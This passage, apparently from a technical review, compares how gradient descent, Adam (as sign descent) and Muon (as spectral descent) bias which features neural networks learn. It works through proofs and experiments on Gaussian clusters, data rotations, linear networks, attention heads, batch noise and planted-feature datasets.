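Sign descent discards the ratio, so a unit with a = +1 that points even slightly upwards takes the step (1, 1), and one that points slightly downwards takes the step (1, −1). Each keeps its initial vertical direction. A unit with a = −1 steps in the opposite direction. If it points upwards, it takes the step (−1, −1), which turns it downwards, and its next step is (−1, 1). The vertical steps cancel, so the unit ends up pointing along (−1, 0).

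In a wide network, a quarter of the units therefore point along (1, 1), a quarter along (1, −1) and half along (−1, 0). For an input with negative x₁ and a larger positive x₂, the first group contributes (x₁ + x₂)/4 to the average output, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes x₁/2, which gives a total of (3x₁ + x₂)/4. By symmetry, the boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, the bent rule from the earlier examples. The slope of this boundary does not depend on ω, so the boundary matches the best one only when ω is close to 3.

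The theorem for sign descent requires μ/σ to be between 0.8 and 1.5. It is stated for ω ≥ 2, but one step of the proof assumes that ω ≥ 1 + √2 (about 2.41).

### The clusters without noise

To include Adam's running averages, Vasudeva and colleagues shrank each cluster to a single point, which let them follow every unit's path exactly. With ω = 2 and μ = 1, the points are (−1.25, 0), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, −1). The set of points that activate a unit depends only on the unit's direction, and the starting weights are so small that the first step determines that direction from then on.

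Consider units with a = +1 that start above the x₁ axis:

- A unit that starts at less than 37 degrees responds to both positive points. Their vertical pulls cancel exactly, so it ends up along x₁ under either rule.
- A unit that starts between 37 and 90 degrees responds only to the upper positive point. Gradient descent moves it towards (0.75, 1) and sign descent towards (1, 1). In both cases it continues to respond only to that point, so it keeps using x₂.
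- A unit that starts between 90 and 143 degrees responds to the upper positive point and the negative one. Gradient descent's first step is proportional to (3.25, 1), which is 17 degrees above the axis. From there the unit responds to both positive points and turns towards x₁. Sign descent's first step is (1, 1), at 45 degrees, where the unit responds only to the upper point and keeps using x₂.
- A unit that starts beyond 143 degrees responds only to the negative point, which pushes it along x₁.

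The two middle ranges are equally wide, so twice as many units use x₂ under sign descent. Units that start below the axis behave the same way, and all units with a = −1 end up along x₁.

| Rule | Units that use only x₁ | Units that also use x₂ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 85.2% | 14.8% | 17.7x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 |
| Sign descent | 70.5% | 29.5% | 4.4x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 |
| Best possible | – | – | 2x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 |

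Adam with β₁ and β₂ both close to 1 gives the same 29.5% as sign descent. Half of these units point along (s, 1) or (s, −1), with s between 0.72 and 1, instead of exactly along the diagonals.

Sign descent loses its advantage in this setting if ω is greater than 2.41. A unit at 45 degrees then responds to both positive points, so its vertical pull is exactly zero and it turns towards x₁ under either rule. With noise, the upper cluster activates such a unit slightly more often than the lower one, and sign descent turns this small difference into a full step. The proof for noisy clusters assumes ω is at least 2.41, so its result for sign descent depends on amplifying a pull that exists only because of noise.

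### The effect on accuracy

Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the bent rule sign(3x₁ + |x₂|) makes fewer errors than the linear rule sign(x₁). For clusters with equal variance in both coordinates, this theorem requires ω between 2 and 12 and μ/σ of at least 0.8ω, so μ/σ must be at least 1.6. But the theorem that sign descent learns the bent rule requires μ/σ of at most 1.5, so no dataset satisfies the conditions of both theorems.

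The bent rule is not always more accurate than the straight one in the cases where sign descent provably learns it. For ω = 2.5 and μ = σ, the bent rule misclassifies about 10.2% of examples and the straight rule 11.0%. For ω = 4.83 and μ = 1.15σ, the bent rule misclassifies 0.33% and the straight rule 0.29%. The best boundary is much steeper in the second case, so the bent rule's boundary, 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, bends too far.

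Vasudeva and colleagues report seven experimental comparisons, all with ω = 2, in which Adam was more accurate than gradient descent by 0.20 to 0.62 percentage points. Most used finite samples. With 5,000 training examples, for instance, Adam's advantage was 0.32 points at μ = 0.3 and 0.595 points at μ = 0.25.

The gaps are small partly because x₁ alone almost solves the task. In one comparison, with μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and exact averages over the data, Adam's advantage was 0.55 percentage points. The straight rule misclassifies only 0.62% of examples there and the bent rule 0.07%, so using the second feature removes nearly nine-tenths of the errors. Adam learned a bent boundary in this comparison even though μ/σ = 3 is outside the range covered by the theorem on sign descent, so that range probably reflects the method of proof more than a real limit.

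### How far the theorems reach

The proofs use the linear loss −y f(x), under which every example keeps the same influence throughout training and the hidden units do not affect one another. Learning an easy feature therefore cannot shrink the gradient needed to learn a second one, which removes one common cause of simplicity bias. The theorems describe how each unit changes direction independently, and do not cover how learning one feature can slow the learning of another. The finite-sample experiments used the logistic loss, and gradient descent still produced a straighter boundary than Adam, so the difference between the optimisers does not depend on the linear loss.

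The restriction to two dimensions may matter more. If the data have extra coordinates that are pure noise, the average gradient for a unit's weight on such a coordinate is generally small but not zero. A unit with a positive weight on a noise coordinate responds more often to examples in which that coordinate is positive, and the contributions of these examples to the gradient do not cancel exactly between the clusters. Gradient descent changes the weight by a correspondingly small amount, but sign descent changes it by a full step, so in some cases the weight on noise can grow as fast as the weight on x₁.

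This is one possible reason Adam's advantage was smaller in higher dimensions. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the advantage fell from 0.55 points in two dimensions to 0.29 in ten. With μ = 0.25 and finite samples, it fell from 0.595 points to 0.203 when Vasudeva and colleagues added 18 noise coordinates. The networks in these comparisons also differed in width, so the extra coordinates may not explain the whole drop.

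### Rotating the data

Sign descent also benefits from having the two informative features along the input coordinates. Rotating all the data leaves the task equally difficult. The boundary that gradient descent learns rotates with the data, but the boundary that sign descent learns may not.

For ω = 2 and μ = σ, the pull on every unit stays within about 19 degrees of the x₁ axis. If the data are rotated anticlockwise by 20 degrees, the pull on every unit with a = +1 has two positive entries, so those units always take the step (1, 1). Units with a = −1 always take the step (−1, −1). The network then learns the straight boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is 25 degrees from the one gradient descent learns. With a rotation of only 5 degrees, some pulls would still point downwards, and the boundary would stay bent.

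DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, proved the general version. For any rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, there are clusters of this type for which sign descent learns a straight boundary along a diagonal. For almost all angles, this boundary is further from the best one than gradient descent's. They conclude that arbitrarily small changes to the data can make Adam generalise much worse. But the clusters in the theorem are chosen after the angle, and the theorem's conditions become stricter as the angle shrinks. It does not show that a tiny rotation would straighten the boundary for every dataset, and the example with ω = 2 indicates that it would not.

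For some datasets, however, a small rotation is enough. When DePavia and colleagues set ω = 4.83 and μ = 1.15σ and rotated the data by 5.6 degrees, both Adam and sign descent learned the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The result was the same when the researchers trained the output weights and added bias terms. This line misclassifies about 3.0% of examples, about ten times gradient descent's 0.29%. The rotation therefore reduces accuracy far more than the bent boundary could have improved it, since the bent boundary was no better than the straight one on the unrotated data.

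As a remedy, DePavia and colleagues also propose choosing the coordinates from the data. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at many random weight settings, average the outer products of these gradients, and run Adam along the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. They prove that the learned boundary then rotates with the data. They show only by experiment that it is also bent, and they had to raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 3 to get this result. With ε = 3 but without the new coordinates, the boundary was almost straight even on unrotated data.

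Adam's performance on large networks also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam performed significantly worse on a 125-million-weight GPT-2 language model after a random rotation of the weight space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) describes a similar test that rotates the gradients, computes Adam's step from them, and rotates the step back. These rotations mix weights throughout the network, whereas rotating the data mixes only the weights that each first-layer unit applies to the input. The GPT-2 result suggests that Adam works well in a network's ordinary coordinates, but it concerns how well training works, not how many features the network learns.

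## Proofs about Muon and minibatch noise

Rotating the data can change which boundary Adam learns, but spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, does not have this problem. If the inputs to a layer rotate, the singular vectors of its gradient rotate with them, and spectral descent still takes an equal step along each one. This makes its behaviour on linear networks fairly easy to calculate.

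### Equal growth in a two-layer linear network

Consider again a mode of strength λ in a two-layer linear network, with weights u and v in the two layers and an overall weight of θ = uv. The gradient for u has size v(λ − θ), and the gradient for v has size u(λ − θ). If the layers line up with the modes, these sizes are singular values of the two gradient matrices, and spectral descent replaces each of them with one. Both weights then grow at a constant rate until θ reaches λ. If they start equal, then u = v = √θ, and with the same change of time unit as for gradient flow,

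dθ/dt = √θ sign(λ − θ)

So √θ grows at the constant rate 1/2, whatever the strength of the mode. The mode is half learned at time 2(√(λ/2) − √θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting value of θ.

Under spectral descent, if modes of strength 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the strong mode is half learned at time 2.8 and complete at 3.9, while the weak mode is half learned at 1.4 and complete at 1.9. Gradient flow learns the strong mode first. The starting value matters much less under spectral descent than under gradient flow, and reducing it to a millionth hardly changes the spectral descent times.

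Until time 1.9, both modes have the same overall weight, so the product of the two weight matrices has an effective rank of 2. The effective rank then falls to 1.65 as the strong mode continues to grow. Under gradient flow, it instead rises from close to 1 to 1.65. The two methods end with the same linear function, so measuring effective rank only at the end of training would not distinguish them.

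The equal-rate result comes from Vasudeva and colleagues' paper on Muon and imbalanced data. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a version with slightly different assumptions. Vasudeva and colleagues also extended the result to deeper networks, where extra layers bring the finishing times closer together. If both modes start near zero, a mode of strength 4 takes four times as long to finish as a mode of strength 1 in a one-layer network, twice as long with two layers and 1.6 times as long with three. Under gradient flow, by contrast, extra layers increase the relative delay between modes.

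The one-layer analysis also allows input directions to have different variances. In the data, each class is a Gaussian cluster, the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, and some classes are more common than others. Each class corresponds to one mode, and more common classes have more variance along their modes. Gradient descent learns each mode at a rate equal to the variance along it, while spectral descent learns all modes at the same rate.

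In one example from Vasudeva and colleagues, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. When the weight for the most common class reaches 75% of its final value, the weight for the rarest class is at 98% under spectral descent but only 51% under gradient descent. They prove that spectral descent therefore has a lower loss on the rarest class early in training. The advantage disappears if training continues, because both methods converge to the same solution.

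The weak modes in this example are real classes, so learning them early is useful. In a small training set, a weak mode may instead reflect random noise, and spectral descent would learn it just as quickly. Early stopping would then protect less against overfitting than it does with gradient descent.

### Saddle points

A *saddle point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The two-layer network has one where the strong mode is complete and both weights of the weak mode, u and v, are zero. Changing only one of these weights has no effect on the output because the other is zero, but increasing both would reduce the loss.

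Gradient descent from small weights passes close to this point, because the weak mode's weights are still tiny when the strong mode has been fully learned. The gradient is also tiny there, so the loss stays on a plateau until the weak mode has grown. With more modes, there is a saddle point after each one, and gradient descent slows down near each. Dragutinović and colleagues show that the time needed to leave a saddle point is inversely proportional to the strength of the next mode.

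Spectral descent enlarges a tiny gradient to full size, so it quickly leaves the first saddle point, where all weights are zero. It then stays away from the other saddle points because the weak modes are fully learned before the strong ones. In the example, the overall weights rise together to (1, 1), and then the strong mode continues alone to (4, 1). If spectral descent starts exactly at a saddle point, it has no special ability to leave, because a zero gradient gives no direction.

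Steps of fixed size also make spectral descent overshoot when a mode reaches its target, then reverse and overshoot again, so the learning rate has to fall for training to converge. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, show that halving the learning rate at every step is enough once the weights are close to the solution. They also note that large steps can trap the weights near zero. For example, if u = −0.01, v = 0.01 and each step has size 0.02, one step gives u = 0.01 and v = −0.01, and the next reverses this.

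### How the layers line up with the modes

The calculations above assume the layers line up with the modes from the start. Rhee and colleagues study how the layers come to line up when training starts from small random weights. They train two matrices so that their product matches a target matrix, which is the same problem as training a two-layer linear network on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They derive the speed of alignment in very small cases and check it in larger simulations, but do not prove the result in general.

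If there are more hidden units than modes, the product of the two matrices aligns easily with the target, and the main task is aligning the two layers with each other. In the small case, the misalignment falls as 1/t⁴. It disappears sooner when the starting weights are smaller, so assuming alignment is fairly reasonable for wide networks that start from small weights.

Spectral descent learns modes in parallel only if the network has enough hidden units to represent them separately. Rhee and colleagues analyse a single unit that has the same weights in both layers, with two modes of strength s and 1. The gradient is then a single vector, and spectral descent changes only its length. The unit therefore follows the same path as under gradient descent, though at a different speed, and turns towards the strong mode. The fraction of its weight vector's squared length along the weak mode falls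 like 1/t^1.5 for s = 4, but only like 1/t^0.18 for s = 1.1.

### Attention heads

Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. An attention layer has several *heads*, each with its own key, query and value weights. The proof is for *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax function that normally determines how much each position contributes.

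The task is to infer a linear rule from examples. Each sequence contains inputs x with outputs w · x, where w is different for every sequence, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. There are as many heads as directions, and each head starts out aligned with one of them.

A head's contribution is the product of three weights, one each from its key, query and value. If all three start at a small value ε, the head stays on a plateau for a time of about 1/(λ²ε) under gradient flow, where λ is now the variance of the inputs in the head's direction. Under spectral descent, all three weights grow at the same constant rate in every head, and a head finishes learning at time λ^(−1/3) if the sequences are very long.

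Suppose two directions have variances of 8 and 1, and ε = 0.01. Under gradient flow, the plateaus last about 1.6 and 100 units of time, so the network learns one head long before the other. Under spectral descent, the heads finish at times 0.5 and 1. Unlike in the linear network, the head for the stronger direction finishes first under both methods, because the model must divide out the input variance to recover w, and so a direction with more variance needs a smaller weight.

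The starting alignment is a stronger assumption for spectral descent than for gradient flow. Under gradient flow, a head's weights grow fastest in the direction with the most variance, so the head tends to turn towards that direction. Under spectral descent, the weights grow at the same rate in every direction, so the early dynamics don't push a head to specialise. Dragutinović and colleagues still found that all heads grew at the same time in simulations without this assumption. The theorem therefore supports parallel growth, but it does not explain why each head would learn a separate feature.

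### A shared and a class-specific component

The modes in the linear network are independent, but Ruan and colleagues study classes that partly share their features, as dog breeds do. They divide the classes into m blocks of n. The input for each class has the value a in a coordinate shared by its block, b in a coordinate of its own, and zeros elsewhere, with 0 < a ≤ b. A one-layer linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and learns to tell all mn classes apart, using the whole dataset for each very small step.

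For every method they consider, the matrix of class scores (not the layer weights discussed earlier) has only two distinct nonzero singular values, u and v. The first measures how well the classifier separates classes within a block, and the second measures how well it separates the blocks. Since u occurs m(n − 1) times and v occurs m − 1 times, the ratio v/u determines the effective rank. When v/u is above 1, increasing it lowers the effective rank.

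The shared coordinate makes blocks easier to separate than the classes within them. Passing the inputs through the classifier multiplies v by √(a²n + b²) and u by b. Spectral descent gives both kinds of direction equal weight in the classifier itself, so its ratio stays at

v/u = √(1 + a²n/b²)

Gradient descent starts at the square of this ratio, 1 + a²n/b², because the imbalance in the inputs affects both the gradient and the scores. Adam, in the form of sign descent, gives each class equal weights on its block's coordinate and its own coordinate. All n classes in a block reinforce the shared coordinate, so the ratio stays at 1 + an/b.

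For a = b = 1 and n = 4, the ratio is about 2.2 for Muon and 5 for Adam. The table also gives the effective rank for four such blocks, computed from the squared singular values. The largest possible value is 15.

| Method | v/u | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Muon (spectral descent) | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Adam (sign descent) | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gradient descent, at the start | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gradient descent, in the limit of zero loss | 1 | 15 |

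Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon has a higher effective rank than Adam whenever the two have the same training loss. Their comparison with gradient descent excludes extremely small losses, and the last row shows why. As the loss falls, gradient descent's updates increasingly correct the remaining errors, which are mostly confusions within blocks. The difference v − u approaches a constant while both values keep growing, so their ratio falls towards 1. In this example, gradient descent becomes more balanced than Muon once the loss has fallen from 2.8 to about 0.001.

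They also prove that Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at the same loss, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. In the example, the margin at a loss of 0.1 is about 4.1 for Muon and 3.5 for Adam. The highest other score belongs to a class from the same block, so putting more weight on separating classes within blocks increases the margin.

The theorem concerns how evenly a classifier uses its features, not how many it uses. All three methods separate the classes along the same 15 directions, and both the shared and the class-specific components affect the scores throughout. A higher effective rank here is therefore weaker evidence of feature diversity than the bent boundary that sign descent learned on the Gaussian clusters, where gradient descent ignored one coordinate. The methods also rank differently in the two cases, since Adam is less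 balanced here than gradient descent whenever a is smaller than b, except perhaps at the very beginning.

### Noise from small batches

All of these results use the gradient on the whole training set, but in practice Muon uses random batches. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches can restore the sequential learning that spectral descent removes.

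They again consider a two-layer linear network that lines up with its modes. Without noise, the direction of each step depends only on the sign of the gap λ − θ. They add random Gaussian noise to this gap, with a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the loss, so that the noise shrinks as the network fits the data. The noise sometimes reverses the sign, and the steps partly cancel. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, the average step is

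E[sign(λ − θ + noise)] = erf((λ − θ)/(s√2))

where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For a positive gap, this average equals the probability that the noise is smaller in size than the gap.

Suppose two modes have gaps of 4 and 1. If s = 0.5, the average steps are 1.00 and 0.95, so the modes still grow at almost the same rate. If s = 10, the average steps are 0.31 and 0.08, a ratio of 3.9 to 1, which is nearly the ratio of the gaps. Strong noise therefore makes the expected step roughly proportional to the gradient with respect to the network's overall weights. After a change in the unit of time, each mode follows

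dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ)

Approximating the error function with a straight line works throughout training because the noise scales with the loss. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps, so no single gap can be large compared with the square root of the loss. For σ = 3, the approximation overestimates the average step by at most about 4%.

Noise of this kind has no such effect on gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the noisy gradient and the noise averages out. Jacobs and Burkholz show that the result for spectral descent extends beyond Gaussian noise to any symmetric noise whose probability density is smooth and positive near zero, even if its variance is infinite.

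### The strength of the restored ordering

With L layers, the equation becomes dθ/dt = θ^(1−1/L) (λ − θ). As L grows, the right-hand side approaches θ(λ − θ), which is the same as for gradient flow in a two-layer network. The table gives the times at which the modes of strength 4 and 1 are half learned, again starting at 0.001. The unit of time differs between rows.

| Method | Strong mode | Weak mode | Weak divided by strong |
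|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral descent, no noise, 2 layers | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 2 layers | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 20 layers | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Gradient flow, 2 layers | 2.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

Under strong noise, the strong mode is again learned first, but with two layers the learning of the two modes still overlaps considerably. When the strong mode is 99% learned, the weak one is already at 83% of its final value, compared with 2.5% under gradient flow. Smaller starting weights would not increase the delay much, because the weak mode never takes more than twice as long as the strong one to become half learned.

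The reason is that the noise model leaves out part of what slows gradient descent. Under gradient flow, a weight in one layer grows slowly if the matching weight in the other layer is small. In the noise model, the small weight multiplies both the gap and the noise, so it doesn't affect the sign. Noise therefore restores the influence of the gap but not that of the small weight.

The theorem explains why Muon learns the strong modes first, but Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their equation gives weaker delays than they observe. When they trained a two-layer linear network on batches of one example, Muon learned five modes in a clear sequence, with or without momentum. They suggest that the equation may underestimate the delays because their model spreads noise equally over all modes, while real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions.

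Momentum should weaken the smoothing, because it averages the gradient over many batches before Muon takes the sign. With a typical momentum of 0.95 and independent noise in each batch, the ratio of noise to gradient falls to about a sixth of its single-batch value. The amount of sequential learning that remains in a large model therefore depends on the momentum as well as the batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz also report that smaller batches lower the effective rank of weight matrices in vision and language models.

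### Which features noisy training leaves out

When features are redundant, the order in which a network learns them can affect whether it uses a feature at all. Jacobs and Burkholz prove a result about this for *diagonal linear networks*, which output a weighted sum of the input coordinates. Each weight θⱼ is a product of L factors, one per layer. In these networks, spectral descent reduces to sign descent.

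Suppose the only training example has the input (2, 1) and the target 2. Any weights with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit it perfectly, so the network could use either coordinate or both. Sign descent without noise changes all factors at the same rate and ends with θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.67. With strong noise, the factors for the first coordinate grow twice as fast because its gradient is twice as large. If all factors start close to zero, those for the first coordinate end up twice as large. Each weight is the product of L factors, so θ₁ ends up 2^L times as large as θ₂. With two layers, the weights are 0.89 and 0.22, so the network still uses both coordinates. With 20 layers, θ₁ is about a million times as large as θ₂, and the network effectively ignores the second coordinate.

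The general theorem states that, among all weights that fit the training data, noisy sign descent from very small and balanced starting values selects those that minimise

Σ |θⱼ|^(1+1/L)

The exponent falls from 1.5 for two layers to 1.05 for 20, and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. An exponent of 1 favours solutions in which many weights are exactly zero, as does gradient flow from small starting weights, at any depth. Noise and depth together therefore reduce the number of features the output uses. The proof covers only diagonal networks, in which the layers cannot mix coordinates, so it does not establish the same penalty for Muon on full weight matrices.

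Jacobs and Burkholz tested the prediction on 40 examples with 100 input coordinates each, only five of which affected the target. With 20 layers, sign descent on the full dataset fitted the examples but spread its weights over many coordinates. Training on one example at a time or adding artificial noise to the full gradient recovered the five correct coordinates. With two layers, the noisy runs came closer to the correct weights than the noiseless run but did not recover them exactly, which is consistent with an exponent of 1.5.

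## Experiments with planted features

The proofs about optimisers cover small or linear networks and mostly simplified update rules. Planted-feature datasets let researchers test deeper networks and practical optimisers, and Morwani and colleagues note that features are easier to define in such data. Shah and colleagues built several of these datasets in 2020, including Dominoes, which later papers have reused.

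"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" ranks features by how many thresholds a classifier needs to read the label from them. A linear coordinate, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one. A coordinate along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. One of the paper's datasets has one linear coordinate and 49 banded ones, each of which determines the label by itself. After training with SGD, swapping all 49 banded coordinates between examples had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes, whereas swapping the linear one reduced their performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 banded coordinates. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing.

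Experiments with Dominoes images gave the same result. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear coordinate carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Any one of the 49 seven-band coordinates was enough for 100%. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% on new data. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and reported the best network of each size, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

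Simplicity bias also makes separately trained networks more alike. When all coordinates had five bands, different networks relied on different coordinates, and averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy from roughly 75% to about 95%. When the data included a noisy linear coordinate, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging did not help.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks with Adam and RMSprop on two of the banded datasets, using four activation functions. These networks ignored the complex features, as the SGD networks did. This seems to conflict with the finding of Vasudeva and colleagues that networks trained with Adam learn to use a second coordinate. One possible reason is that Shah and colleagues randomly rotate their synthetic data, which can remove Adam's advantage, as DePavia and colleagues showed for Gaussian clusters. Another is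 that the simplest coordinate in each dataset (linear in one, five bands in the other) fits every training example, leaving no errors for a second feature to correct.

### SGD and Adam on images with an easy cue

To compare the two optimisers, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the digit images with a red or green corner patch, then tested it on images with the colours reversed.

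| Optimiser | Accuracy with reversed patches | Agreement with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

A network that used only the patch would score 0% on these images, and one that used only the digit would score close to 100%. Both networks therefore gave the digit considerable weight, and the Adam network gave it more. Adam can thus have an advantage even when the easy cue matches the label in every training image, as the patch did here. But telling zeros from ones and twos is also fairly easy, much easier than separating classes that alternate in seven bands.

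The agreement scores add little to this. With two classes, the accuracies of two classifiers can differ by at most the share of images on which they disagree. The linear classifier's accuracy must therefore be between 62.1% and 71.1% according to the SGD row, and at least 70% according to the Adam row, which leaves a range of 70% to 71.1%. So the Adam network was right on nearly all of the 16% of images where it and the linear classifier disagreed. Its low agreement mostly results from its higher accuracy and is not separate evidence of a more complex boundary. The linear classifier was also more accurate than the SGD network, so a simpler boundary did not mean more reliance on the patch.

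In the Dominoes experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, the photograph always predicted the label, but the digit matched it in only 95% or 99% of the training images. They trained two ResNets of different depths from random weights. All scores in the table are worst-group accuracies.

| Network and digit reliability | Optimiser | Ordinary images | Digit replaced with black | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
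| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, 95% | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Adam | 9.6% | 18.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | Adam | 0.1% | 3.3% | 69.1% |

The scores on ordinary images depend on which feature controls the output when the two conflict. Even the best of these networks scored only 14.2% on the worst group, because it followed the digit in about 86% of cases. When the digit was 99% reliable, all four networks followed it almost every time. Adam's advantage is therefore mainly in the representation. In the ResNet-18 with a 95% reliable digit, Adam cut the decoded error on the worst group from 29.0% to 15.3%.

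The training images with a misleading digit seem to matter for both optimisers. The 95% setting has five times as many of them as the 99% setting, and its decoded accuracy was 11 to 14 points higher in every comparison. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding of complete reliance on the digit when there were no such images.

### Whether the learning rates were comparable

A comparison of optimisers can be misleading if one of them has a poorly chosen learning rate, especially because large learning rates may change which features a network learns. For the patch images, Vasudeva and colleagues report one learning rate per optimiser, 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. They trained both networks to the same loss, so neither fitted the data less well than the other, but SGD could still have reached a different solution with another learning rate.

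The Dominoes comparison is more doubtful. Vasudeva and colleagues again report one learning rate for each optimiser, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. Shah and colleagues trained on the same kind of images using SGD with momentum and an initial rate of 0.05, 50 times higher. The studies used different networks, so 0.05 might not have been the best choice here, but SGD may well have been at a disadvantage. The Dominoes results are good evidence that these two training recipes lead to different representations, but weaker evidence that Adam's update rule causes the difference.

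### The Boolean task

Vasudeva and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser in their experiment with lists of 50 values, each 1 or −1. The core feature is a *staircase function* of eight of the values, which equals 1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₈ ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. The spurious feature is a single other value, which agrees with the core feature in 90% of the examples. A network can learn the staircase in steps, because the first few terms already give a partial answer.

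A rule that uses half of the core values could match the SGD network's decoded core correlation of 0.51, but matching the Adam network's 0.87 requires information about all eight. For random inputs, the eight products behave like independent coin flips, and the core feature is their majority vote, with ties counted as 1. Ties occur in 27% of cases, so always answering 1 gives a correlation of 0.27. The best rule scores 0.43 if it uses only x₁ to x₃, 0.57 if it also uses x₄, and 0.73 if it uses the first seven values.

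The SGD network's accuracy on new data from the training distribution was 89.6%, about the 90% that the spurious value alone would give. The Adam network's was 97.9%. Both networks learned the spurious value early in training. It remained easy to decode from the SGD network but became harder to decode from the Adam network as its representation of the core feature improved.

The size of Adam's advantage depends strongly on the starting weights. The scores above come from the initialisation scheme with the largest gap of the four tested. Across all four, the core correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 for SGD and from 0.84 to 0.89 for Adam, and Adam led by at least 0.08 in each. Adam also led when Vasudeva and colleagues made the staircase one step longer. In that version, Adam scored 0.70 and SGD scored 0.23, below the 0.27 that x₁ alone would give.

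### A faint pixel and a bright pixel

In all of these experiments, the spurious feature was the easier one. Dragutinović and colleagues tested a case where the core feature could be stronger. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose location indicated the label, and varied the pixel's brightness. They tuned the learning rate separately for SGD, Adam and Muon.

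On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. This reversal also occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. At the default brightness, SGD also did better than Adam. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

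Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order in which deep linear networks learn features. If the digit (the core feature) is stronger, gradient descent learns most of it before the pixel (the spurious feature) has much effect, so for a while the output depends almost entirely on the digit. Spectral descent learns both at the same rate, so the network relies partly on the pixel from the start. If the pixel is stronger, gradient descent learns it first, and the early network depends almost entirely on it. Spectral descent then has the advantage, because it learns the digit at the same time as the pixel.

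This account explains the order of learning better than the final result. In the linear theory, gradient descent and spectral descent end with the same function, but the SGD and Muon networks differed at the end of training. Dragutinović and colleagues allow for this by assuming different final strengths for the two optimisers. They choose these strengths by hand to resemble the measured curves, rather than deriving them from the brightness of the pixel.

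The comparison across brightness levels also uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training. Stopping at that point in practice would require test images without the pixel, and anyone who had those could also retrain the last layer on them.

A new last layer trained on the final hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel throughout training, whichever optimiser had trained the network. The optimisers therefore changed how much the output relied on each feature, but removed neither from the representation. In Dominoes, decoded accuracy also differed between optimisers. The digits may be too easy to classify for this test to reveal a difference, since Nam and colleagues found that even random convolutional features were enough to classify them well.

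### Shared structure in the routing task

Sequential learning may also help a network find one rule that covers many cases. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task from Saxe and colleagues. The task has seven input sources, which could stand for kinds of data such as text and images, and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must produce the same target vector for a given number whatever the source and destination. The network has a linear encoder for each source, a linear decoder for each destination, and a shared 64 × 64 linear layer between them.

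Training pairs source 1 only with destinations 1 and 2, source 2 only with destinations 2 and 3, and so on up to source 7, which it pairs with destinations 7 and 1. This covers 14 of the 49 possible pairs. Because neighbouring sources share a destination, a network that converts every source to a common code for the four numbers will also handle the other 35 pairs correctly. But the shared layer is large enough for the network to learn each training pair separately, without a common code.

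SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the number of dimensions the task needs. The network trained with spectral descent did poorly on unseen pairs, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

This is probably because a direction in the shared layer that serves many pairs receives a gradient from all of them. Under gradient descent, such directions grow faster than those that serve a single pair, and they fit the data first. Spectral descent removes this advantage.

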